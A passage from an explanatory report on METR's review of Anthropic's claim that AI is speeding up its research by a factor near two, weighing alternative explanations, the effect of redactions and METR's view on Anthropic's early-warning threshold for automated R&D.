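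Other factors may explain the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and suggested that Anthropic's much stronger Mythos models had produced a one-time jump, followed by a smaller acceleration. Allowing for the jump reduced the increase in pace to between 1.6 and 1.7 times, so it would explain part of the result but not most of it. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor. But Anthropic was presumably hiring in the earlier period too, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if it sped up or the new staff contributed more. One researcher favored a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

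The 80% is hard to judge mainly because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, which it said it did to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both sides remained very uncertain about it. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic behind the 1.9 much better than the reasoning behind the 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

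METR does not seem to have found what it hoped or expected to find. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR (2026) had earlier criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse and whose answers were probably poorly calibrated.

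Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording was more cautious. In August the company announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. From the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
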